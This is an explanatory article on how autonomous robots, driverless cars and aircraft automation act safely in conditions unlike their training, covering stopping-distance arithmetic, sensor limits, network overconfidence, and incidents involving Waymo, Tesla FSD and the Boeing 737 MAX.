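# Safe Physical Action by Autonomous Systems in Conditions They Were Not Trained For

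## Machines that act on the world, and the conditions they were trained for

An autonomous system uses sensor data to choose physical actions, without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, robot arms, warehouse vehicles and the automatic controllers of power grids. Engineers once wrote the rules for these machines by hand, and still do for many of them, but increasingly a neural network learns the rules from recorded examples or from trial and error in a simulator. These networks tend to do well in conditions that resemble their training conditions. In other conditions they may do well or badly, and it is often impossible to tell which from their output.

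*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. Factory operators can arrange the lighting, parts and people around a robot. People have much less control over these conditions in homes, on streets and on busy warehouse floors. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that homes keep changing and have people and animals in them. The safety of a robot's next movement can depend on what an object contains or what happened to it an hour ago.

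In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave an early general statement of the problem. They imagined a cleaning robot that had found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors and then used them in an office, or that met a pet for the first time and tried to wash it with soap. They worried most that a trained system can be wrong with high confidence, so that nothing prompts a person to check. They wanted a system in new conditions to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

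### From state to action and back

A machine of this kind runs a loop, usually many times a second. The loop starts from the state, which is the true condition of the machine and its surroundings, including everything that no sensor reports. Sensors turn part of the state into an observation, such as a camera image, a set of laser distances and the speed of each wheel. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns observations and instructions into actions. Motors carry out the action, the action changes the state, and the sensors report on the changed state. In a simplified form of the notation that Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) use in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, one turn of the loop reads:

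oₜ = O(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(a | oₜ, l),  sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state, o the observation, l the instruction, a the action, O the sensors, π the policy and T the physics. The policy has no access to s, so if two states produce the same observation, it gives the same distribution of actions in both, even when they call for very different actions. Giving the policy several recent observations instead of one helps only if the two states have already produced different readings.

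Many machines also keep a running estimate of the state, such as a map marked with the machine's own position. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) distinguishes this estimate from the true state, because noise, blocked views, drift and delay can make the two differ while the software keeps running normally.

In a modular robot, one component interprets the sensor data, another plans, and a third turns the plan into motor commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is instead a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction more or less directly into robot movements. In either design, several control loops run at different speeds. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, report that a learned policy usually issues target positions 5 to 50 times a second, while a simpler controller underneath, running at up to 1,000 times a second, moves the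 joints towards them. A large VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute an output, which is too long to compute each target separately, so it issues a batch of targets covering the next half second to two seconds.

While the machine executes the part of the batch it will use, the policy takes in no new observations. If something gets in the way, only the lower controller responds, by continuing to push towards the commanded position. Some systems remove the pauses between batches by computing the next batch while the current one runs. But *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) notes that this method still relies on the state when the computation began, so a change during the computation does not affect the result.

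### A robot, an obstacle and a floor that may be wet

A wheeled robot is carrying a load down a warehouse aisle towards an obstacle at 2 metres per second, somewhat faster than most people walk. The floor may be dry or covered with a thin film of water, and the robot's sensors give nearly the same readings in both cases. A braking point that is safe on the dry floor may lead to a collision on the wet one, because the wheels grip less and the robot needs more room to stop.

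PolyU's *Autonomous Mobile Robot (AMR)*, a page on equipment at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, lists four MiR250 robots with a top speed of 2.0 metres per second. Their sensors are two laser scanners, a front-facing 3D camera and eight proximity sensors, which are good at finding objects but do not directly measure how slippery the floor is. Manufacturers address this limitation partly by stating conditions of use. Omron's *Autonomous Mobile Robots LD Series*, the data sheet for a family of similar machines, requires a floor free of water, oil, dirt and debris. This requirement is a simple example of an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate, and it protects people only while someone keeps the floor dry.

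In the following sections, "context" means the facts about the surroundings that decide whether an action is safe, such as the wet floor, a person hidden behind a shelf, or a full cup in a robot's gripper. Some context is easy to see, but floor friction is not. Gao and colleagues classify it separately, as an unobserved change to the scene that alters the right behaviour. Robotics research has rarely tested for such changes. Of the fifteen earlier benchmarks, datasets and training efforts in their comparison, only two varied a hidden property of an object, such as its mass or friction.

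### How conditions of use come to differ from training

The training distribution is the range of situations that supplied the training data, together with how often each occurred. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the conditions of use. Such shifts are common. For example, hospitals buy different scanners and cities paint their lanes differently. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call these shifts the norm rather than the exception.

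In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) sort distribution shifts by which part of the relation between inputs (x) and right answers (y) has changed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of right answers for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. Their example is a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Power lines look different at night, but the model should still identify them as power lines.

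Under label shift, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. This happens when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with many more people on foot. Pedestrians look much the same in both countries, but the detector should judge ambiguous images differently. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to appear when a person is present as when nobody is. If people are present in 1 percent of scenes, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the shape is a person at about 4 percent. If they are present in 20 percent of scenes, the chance is 50 percent. A detector that still uses the first estimate in the second country will miss too many people.

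Under concept shift, the same input calls for a different output than it did in training. As a drone's motors wear out, a familiar command produces a different movement, and a learned model of how the drone flies can become dangerously inaccurate. The change can also be sudden, when something the sensors do not report differs between training and use. The wet warehouse floor is an example if the training runs took place on dry floors, because the right moment to brake changes while the image and the speed stay the same.

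Real changes often mix these kinds, and it can be hard to tell which has occurred. Amodei and colleagues observed that the assumption of pure covariate shift is very strong and untestable, because a machine in use receives inputs without the right answers. They found this especially troubling for safety, since a method that relies on the assumption could fail without any sign.

Even small changes in conditions can hurt a robot's performance. *HAF-VLA* (2026) compares a new vision-language-action model with an existing one, π0.5, in box-carrying tests with a humanoid robot. Moving the target table by 30 centimetres lowered the new model's task score by 13 percentage points and π0.5's by 30. Dimming the lights lowered the scores by 3 and 10 points, respectively. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern across six openly available robot models. Success averaged 58 percent when the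 camera viewpoint changed and 60 percent when the robot itself changed, while the models largely coped with changes in lighting. The paper's explanation is that the robot's actions depend on how positions in the image correspond to positions in space, and moving the camera or altering the robot changes that correspondence. How odd a scene looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how badly a policy will perform in it. These scores measure task completion, and a failed task may be harmless.

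### Asking where a model is competent

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, when it is unlike the situations in the training data. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no generally agreed definition of the term. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show why one is hard to find. They brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. Someone has to choose the step at which the photographs count as OOD.

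A second approach, which Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty, focuses on which inputs a particular model handles well enough for the job, rather than on how two distributions differ. Guérin and colleagues give a strict version for classifiers. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, so two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes.

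Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign that a model will make an error. A model may be right about an unfamiliar input, as the classifier was about most of the slightly brightened photographs, so a machine that stops for every such input will be of little use. A model may also be wrong about an input that resembles its training data, which is more dangerous because a check for unfamiliarity will miss it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a more recent paper on aircraft landing by camera, also treats unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for error at best.

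A model can fail even when conditions have not shifted from those it was trained for, mainly because some inputs are rare. Training data are a finite sample, so something that happens once in a million miles of ordinary driving may appear in them once or never. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the driverless-car company Waymo, describes a search of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes, such as furniture in the road or another car cutting in. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those. The remaining scenes, divided among eleven categories, cover roughly 2,000 miles, or about 0.03 percent of the total. The exact share depends on what counts as difficult, but a network that minimises its average error over all the miles gains very little from getting these ones right.

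*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the safety problem for driverless cars to the rarity of dangerous events and the enormous number of ways in which road, weather and traffic can combine. Even a large collection of dangerous events therefore covers few of the possible ones.

The competence view has its own difficulty, because checking whether a model is right about an input requires the right answer, which isn't available to a robot working in a warehouse aisle. The view gives designers a better target for tests on data with known answers, but it doesn't give a machine in use a way to tell whether it has met that target. How accurate a model needs to be also depends on the rest of the machine. Sinha and colleagues remark that a drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown species will probably come to no harm, but the same error with a nearby tree may make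 it crash.

### What is different about physical action

An image classifier can decline to answer when it receives a strange picture, but a robot must always do something, and even coasting is an action. The robot must also choose the correct action while it can still make a difference. The warehouse robot covers 10 to 60 centimetres in the time a large VLA needs for one computation, and 1 to 4 metres during a batch of movements lasting half a second to two seconds.

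Mass makes this worse. The largest robot in Omron's series weighs 148 kilograms with its battery and carries up to 250 more, so a fully loaded one can hit something with a mass of nearly 400 kilograms, and cancelling its task does not stop it from moving.

Harm may also be permanent. Amodei and colleagues point out that a bad move in a video game loses some points, while a bad move by a robot helicopter may destroy the machine. Tsai and colleagues add that the physical world has no simple reset. A robot that abandons a job while holding a full container still has to put the container down.

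Finally, a robot's actions affect its later inputs. If it turns left, for example, it sees what is on the left. Standard tests of trained models assume that each input is independent of the other inputs and of the model's earlier actions. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that gathers data while flying slowly and cautiously, which engineers use to model how others around it behave. If the drone then relies on that model to fly aggressively, it creates encounters that the data never contained. Inputs from the same trip also tend to share conditions. Training shuffles together pictures from many trips and all kinds of weather, but a trip in fog may be foggy throughout, so errors that look scattered in a test can occur one after another on the road.

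### Not sensed, misused, or too late

When such a machine does harm, the necessary information went missing at one of three points in the loop, and each calls for a different remedy.

A robot's sensors may not detect a condition that matters for safety. If a wet floor and a dry floor give the same readings, no policy can brake earlier only on the wet one. More training with the same sensors would not help the policy tell them apart. After practice on both floors, it could at best settle on a compromise or drive slowly everywhere. A sensor that responds to the difference would help, as would a deliberate test of the floor or a rule that keeps the robot away from places that may be wet.

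A robot can also fail when the relevant fact is in its observation but does not shape its action as it should. Suppose the camera records the glint of the water, but the policy has learned from its examples that glints come from ceiling lamps and need no response. A better policy with the same sensors could have acted safely. Tsai and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot cannot see where the cord goes, it lacks the fact and should look from another angle. If its own record of the scene includes the snagged cord and it pulls the lamp anyway, the fault lies in a step after observation.

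In the remaining case, the machine reaches the right conclusion too late to act on it. The warehouse robot detects that the floor is wet only when it brakes and its wheels slip, and by then it is too close to stop. Greater accuracy at that point would not help, but a lower speed, a longer view ahead or an earlier touch on the brakes might have let it stop in time.

An accident can involve more than one of these. One example comes from Or, who runs the company STATE16 and argues for an independent check on a machine's commands before they take effect. A warehouse robot has an out-of-date map or a blocked view of a pallet, and its planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A filter for harmful instructions passes the order to fetch a pallet, and the motor controller accepts the speed because the map shows free space. No sensor has detected the hidden pallet, and the robot has relied on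 the old map for too long. By the time the pallet comes into view, there may be no room left to brake.

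## What a machine must sense before it can act safely

Because a policy chooses its actions in the same way in any two states that produce the same observation, some situations defeat it however well it has been trained. If every action open to the machine is unsafe in at least one of two such states, s₁ and s₂, then

P(unsafe action | s₁) + P(unsafe action | s₂) ≥ 1

and in at least one of them the policy acts unsafely half the time or more.

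A robot moving too fast to stop before a fallen pallet has to swerve left or right. If a person is standing out of sight on one side, and both sides are equally likely, the robot will hit the person in half of such cases under any policy, whether it always goes left or picks at random.

Most situations are less stark, because some cautious action is safe in both states. The warehouse robot on a floor that may be wet is an example. From the moment an obstacle comes into view, the distance it needs to stop is

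d = vτ + v²/(2a)

where v is the robot's speed, τ the delay before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration the floor allows. Take a speed of 2 metres per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds. On a dry floor that allows 2 m/s², the robot rolls 0.6 metres during the delay and 1.0 metre while braking, or 1.6 metres in all. If water halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², braking takes 2.0 metres and the total rises to 2.6. With 2.0 metres of clear floor, the robot stops 40 centimetres short of the obstacle when the floor is dry. When it is wet, the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second.

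Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed from which the robot can stop within 2.0 metres, which is about 2.3 metres per second on the dry floor and 1.7 on the wet one. A robot that cannot tell which floor is wet must therefore keep to 1.7 metres per second on both, about 14 percent below its usual speed. With a sensor that detected the water, it could slow down only on the wet floor.

Under Or's general rule for such cases, the software keeps a set of states the machine might be in and permits an action only if it is safe in every one of them. In Or's example, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 20-centimetre margin. A blocked view leaves only 0.8 metres that it can count on as clear, so it should not continue at that speed, even if its route looks sensible.

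The set is hard to choose. If it contains every conceivable state, the robot can hardly move, since there could be a person behind every shelf, but a set that is too small gives no protection against whatever the designers left out. Suppose they considered water but not oil, and a spill cuts the deceleration to 0.5 m/s². At the supposedly safe speed of 1.7 metres per second, the robot now needs 3.4 metres to stop. The same problem applies to the depth of water on a flooded road, or a lamp cord caught out of sight.

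### How much a sensor can contribute

A real sensor's readings in two different states usually overlap rather than match exactly. A wet floor may look slightly shinier on average than a dry one, and a laser scanner may sometimes miss a thin pole. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives a limit on how well any policy can perform with such a sensor.

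Their limit depends on two quantities. One is R⊥, the best average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the robot could achieve blind, by choosing its action without looking at the sensor. The other is the mutual information I(o; s), which measures how much a reading narrows down the state and is zero when the readings have nothing to do with the state. The paper combines them into the sensor's task-relevant information potential (TRIP). In its most familiar version this is

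TRIP = the largest p for which D(p ‖ R⊥) ≤ I(o; s)

D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here D(p ‖ q) measures how far a success rate of p is from a success rate of q. To raise the success rate from R⊥ to p, the sensor must provide at least D(p ‖ R⊥) of information.

No policy can exceed this limit, whatever its network, training method or computing power. If the robot's readings were random and unrelated to its actual state, they would be worthless, and no policy could score above R⊥. The mutual information measures the statistical difference between this imaginary case and the real one. A policy only processes the readings, and processing cannot increase that difference, so the mutual information limits how much the policy's score can differ between the two cases.

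For the robot that must swerve around a pallet, a blind choice succeeds half the time, so R⊥ is 0.5. A tenth of a bit of information about where the person is standing raises the limit on its success rate from 50 percent to about 68 percent. Half a bit raises it to 89 percent, and one full bit to 100 percent.

Some tasks need very little sensing. In one of the paper's examples, a robot starts in a random safe cell of a short row, with a goal in the middle and lava at one end. Over five time steps, it earns 1 point for each step at the goal, 0.1 for each step in another safe cell and nothing in the lava. A robot that ignores its position sensor and moves left, right and right again reaches the goal from every starting cell, with an average score of 3.425. When the sensor's readings are pure noise, the computed upper limit on the average score is 3.5, only slightly above this plan's score.

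Plans made without sensing do worse when obstacles can be anywhere. Majumdar and colleagues also simulated a robot that chooses one of ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders, using a sensor that measures distance along a number of rays. With 5 rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79 percent of the time. They calculated this limit by random sampling, and it holds with 95 percent confidence. With 50 rays, an ordinary neural network avoided collisions about 86 percent of the time, which better software alone could not achieve with 5 rays. Similarly, a network using a sensor with a range of 1.5 metres did better than any policy could with a range of 0.9 metres.

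The calculation requires an accurate statistical model of the sensor and takes a lot of computation for tasks with many steps. It also uses average scores, which can hide a rare hazard. If the floor is wet on one run in a hundred, a robot that always brakes as if it were dry succeeds 99 percent of the time without any friction sensor. The sensor therefore looks almost worthless unless the score counts a collision as much worse than a short delay.

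### Keeping a distance from people

A robot near people needs more room than its own stopping distance, because a person may walk towards it while it brakes. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for the distance at which the robot must start to stop. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, brought the specification's requirements into the standard itself. The formula for this protective separation distance is

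Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

These documents mainly concern robot arms, and driverless warehouse vehicles have a standard of their own, but the same reasoning applies to both. For the warehouse robot at 2 metres per second, the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 2.1 m | 3.7 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
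| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensed area before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor | depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor | depends on the sensor |
| Zᵣ | Possible error in the robot's own position | depends on the robot | depends on the robot |

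If the system does not measure the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 metres per second towards the robot. The first three terms then add up to 3.7 metres on the dry floor and 6.3 on the wet one, more than twice the distance the robot needs for a stationary obstacle. Water increases two of the terms because the robot travels farther while stopping and the person has more time to approach.

The result is only as accurate as its inputs. If the manufacturer measured the braking distance on a dry floor, the result will be too small on a wet one. The formula also works only if the sensors can detect the person, which they can't do through a steel shelf.

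### Hidden areas and the speed they permit

Designers have to decide what a machine should assume about the places it cannot see. The cautious assumption is that someone may step out at any moment. Suppose the warehouse robot has 2.0 metres of clear floor before the end of a shelf, and a person could come round it and walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. To stop before they meet, the robot can drive no faster than about 1.1 metres per second on the dry floor and 0.7 on the wet one.

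Parked vehicles can also hide people from a driverless car's sensors. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the child ran into the road from behind a parked SUV and that, by Waymo's account, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. The child had minor injuries. In a statement in The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*, Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge.

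If so, faster recognition would have made almost no difference. Waymo's cars use laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, but a parked SUV blocks their view too. The car could, however, observe other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which made a hidden child more likely here than on most streets.

Waymo defended the car's performance with a model of human driving. According to the company, a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Energy depends on the square of speed, so an impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. The car does better in this comparison because it reacted quickly, but the comparison takes the situation as given, presumably including the car's initial speed of 17 miles per hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which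 regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation. According to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*, the regulator mainly wants to know whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings, including whether it should have been driving more slowly before it reacted to the child.

Based on Waymo's figures, a slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. A car that braked equally hard from the same point, but started at √(17² − 6²), or about 16 miles per hour, would have stopped at the point of contact. This calculation is rough because the speeds are rounded and a slower car would have been somewhere else when the child ran out.

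If a car assumed there was a child behind every parked vehicle, it would crawl along most city streets. It makes more sense to slow down where visible signs indicate that a hidden person is likely, but then safety depends on the policy having learned what those signs mean.

### Driving with cameras alone

Even with a clear line of sight, a sensor may not work in the current conditions. This is the main issue in a long-running dispute about whether cars can drive safely with cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system now uses only cameras to detect what is on the road. FSD is sold as a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it and be ready to take over.

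Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained the change. He said vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal. He also argued that because people drive with eyes and a brain, cameras and artificial neural networks should be the way to a general solution. Jalopnik replies that a car should use technology that perceives more than a person can, and that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar.

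The first of Musk's reasons may be right about Tesla's software at the time. *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, notes that radar can produce false reflections and misread objects, and that engineers need to combine it carefully with other sensors. But an ideal policy could ignore the radar whenever it was unhelpful, so an extra sensor never lowers the best possible performance. If a car drives worse with radar, the fault is in how its software combines the readings.

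Musk's comparison with people shows that cars can drive about as safely as people do using vision alone, if their cameras and software match human eyes and judgement. People also crash in fog and low sun, and careful drivers slow down or stop when they can't see. Majumdar and colleagues mention the dispute as a motivation for their work but did not calculate a limit for camera-only cars.

Most of the evidence from the road comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, which began in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a pair of summaries from March, lists nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian in November 2023. When Tesla stopped using radar, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software missed common conditions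 that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improved version of the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's analysis concluded that this update might have affected three of the nine crashes. There may have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented it from identifying all of them consistently. In April 2025, Tesla also said that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates glare as a problem.

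On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six more recent incidents for review. This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, and Playtech cautions that the title could be ironic or refer to a narrow technical scenario. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Musk's public claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions" was accurate.

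Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including the one about the radar document. The analysis was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time, so a finding against Tesla would not prove that every car needs radar. A camera-only car could still be safe in glare if it reliably detected the loss of visibility and slowed down early enough, though it would have to give up some trips that a car with radar might complete. Reliable detection and early slowing matter more when nobody can take over. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of its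 Cybercabs. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the Cybercab as lacking a conventional steering wheel and pedals, so warning a passenger would be of little use.

### One false sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX

A broken sensor may keep producing readings that look normal to the software using them, whereas poor visibility affects the whole image. Faulty sensor readings contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, because a wing can lose lift at such angles. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

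Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report that the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the pilots countered it until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, MCAS was using the left sensor, which jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. That crash killed 157 people.

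MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, so training played no part in these accidents, but the argument about indistinguishable states fits them closely. A dangerously steep angle with a working sensor and a normal angle with a broken one gave MCAS the same input, though they called for different actions. The aircraft's other sensor could have distinguished the two states, but its reading wasn't part of MCAS's input.

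With two sensors, a system can detect that one of them is wrong but often not which one. That is enough if some action is safe whichever sensor is wrong. MCAS could safely do nothing, since pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The revised software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. A machine that must keep working after a fault generally needs a third sensor, so that it can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

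Extra copies of a sensor help much less if they tend to fail together, as two cameras do when they face the same low sun. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, they fail together about once in a million flights, 10,000 times as often.

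### How machines gain context

A sensor that works on a different physical principle is less likely to fail at the same time as the others, and it may respond to something they cannot detect. Water absorbs some wavelengths of infrared light strongly, so an infrared sensor can detect a wet patch that looks dry to an ordinary camera. A force sensor in a robot's wrist can help it tell a full cup from an empty one by weight. Each new sensor also has gaps, however, such as a thermal camera that can find a person in the dark but not behind a shelf.

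Maps can supply context that the machine's sensors cannot currently detect, such as the position of a school, a blind corner or a loading door where rain blows in. A map's record of a wall stays accurate for years, but its record of a puddle may be wrong within the hour. Under Or's rule, the set of possible states should grow as information gets older, so an old record of a dry floor would no longer justify driving at full speed.

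Machines can also share what they detect. A robot whose wheels slip can send the location to the rest of the fleet, and a ceiling camera can watch both sides of a blind corner. These warnings may arrive late or not at all, and the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety, because perhaps no robot has driven there recently.

Finally, a machine can act to learn more. A robot that swings wide before a corner sees into the side aisle sooner than one that stays close to the shelf. It can also check the floor by braking briefly and measuring whether its wheels slip. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second and brakes for 0.2 seconds at 1.5 m/s², a rate it can reach on the dry floor but not on the wet one. If the wheels slip, it will have covered about 0.4 metres and slowed to 1.8 metres per second, and it will need another 2.2 metres to stop. It therefore has to start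 the test at least 2.6 metres before the obstacle. The test only covers the floor under the wheels, so it can miss water that begins a metre further on.

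## How a learned policy comes to act confidently and wrongly

A better sensor makes a machine safer only if the policy uses the sensor's readings. The warehouse robot may brake as late as it would on a dry floor even if an infrared sensor clearly shows the wet patch ahead. A confident wrong action is an unsafe or mistaken action that a machine carries out smoothly, with no internal signal of uncertainty. Such actions can happen because a network's confidence does not measure how familiar its input is, and because several rules often fit the training data.

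### Why confidence need not fall on unfamiliar inputs

Many networks that sort inputs into classes also give a probability for each class. The network computes a score for every class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, "wet" and "dry", and scores z₁ and z₂, the probability of "wet" is

P(wet) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)),  where m = z₁ − z₂

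In the simplest network, each score is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, so doubling every reading doubles m. An input with m = 2 gets a probability of 88 percent. Doubling all its readings raises the probability to 98 percent, and multiplying them by five raises it to 99.995 percent. Readings that strong may never have occurred in training and may come from a broken sensor, yet the network gives them more confident predictions than ordinary readings. Its confidence depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between the two classes, and an input far from that boundary can also be far from all the training data.

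The usual training method makes this worse. It minimises −log P for the right answer, which is 0.127 when m = 2 and 0.018 when m = 4. Once the network classifies all its training examples correctly, training can keep lowering this value just by enlarging the weights. That raises the network's confidence everywhere, including where there was no training data.

Practical networks have many layers, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that most of them behave similarly. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score follows a linear formula, fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ.

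Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the number of regions is finite and none of them has dents, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each score changes at its own constant rate, and the class whose score rises fastest pulls ahead without limit:

exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(αx)) → 1  as α → ∞

The only condition is that no two classes have the same weights v in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, fails because the gap between them still grows without limit. Having the network decline to answer below some level of confidence also fails, because its confidence is high.

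Some networks do become less confident on inputs far from their training data. A radial basis function network computes its scores from how close an input is to each training example, so when an input is far from all of them, the scores approach zero and every class gets about the same probability. Most modern networks have no mechanism that lowers their confidence in this way.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it concerns inputs that can grow without limit and pixel brightness has a maximum. The theorem removes a reason to expect a network's confidence to be low in an unfamiliar aisle, but it doesn't prove that the confidence will be high.

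Many robot policies don't compute a confidence. Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5, as well as Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, use a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a batch of commands for the arm and gripper. These commands have the same form whether or not the scene is familiar.

### Several rules that fit the same data

If the floor was wet only near the loading dock, where rain blows in, in all the warehouse robot's training runs, the policy could learn to brake early either when the floor looks wet or when the robot is near the dock. Both rules match every training example, so training gives no basis for choosing the first, and both would score perfectly on a test using further runs from the same warehouse. When a pipe bursts in an aisle far from the dock, a policy with the second rule drives the robot into the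 puddle at full speed.

Researchers call this underspecification. The data do not determine which of several rules the network learns, and those rules lead to different actions in conditions the data do not cover. Which rule it learns can depend on details such as the network's design or its random starting values. A thousand more runs of the same sort would not help, but a single run in a wet aisle away from the dock, or at the dock on a dry day, would at least be evidence against the wrong rule.

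### Moving the camera or the arm

Researchers have looked for such shortcuts mainly in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks on a tabletop, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Good VLAs complete more than 90 percent of the tasks. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects are moved by amounts too small to see. A policy that had memorised its movements could therefore score almost as well as one that understood the task.

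*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much ten models depend on familiar conditions by changing one condition at a time. One of them, π0, succeeded in 94.2 percent of the original tasks, but in only 15.8 percent when the camera was moved and 6.6 percent when the arm started in a different pose.

Later models do far better. On the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, π0 scores 53.6 percent. *Flex-π* (2026) tested the released version of π0.5 on the same tasks and reports 85.7 percent. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 scores 75.4 percent with a moved camera and 77.5 percent with a different starting pose.

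These scores depend somewhat on who runs the test. The version of π0.5 that *One View, One Action* (2026) used for comparison scored about 77 percent overall, against 88.1 percent for the paper's own model. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5's success with a moved camera varied across LIBERO's four groups of tasks, from 49 percent for the longest tasks to 84 percent for the group where it did best.

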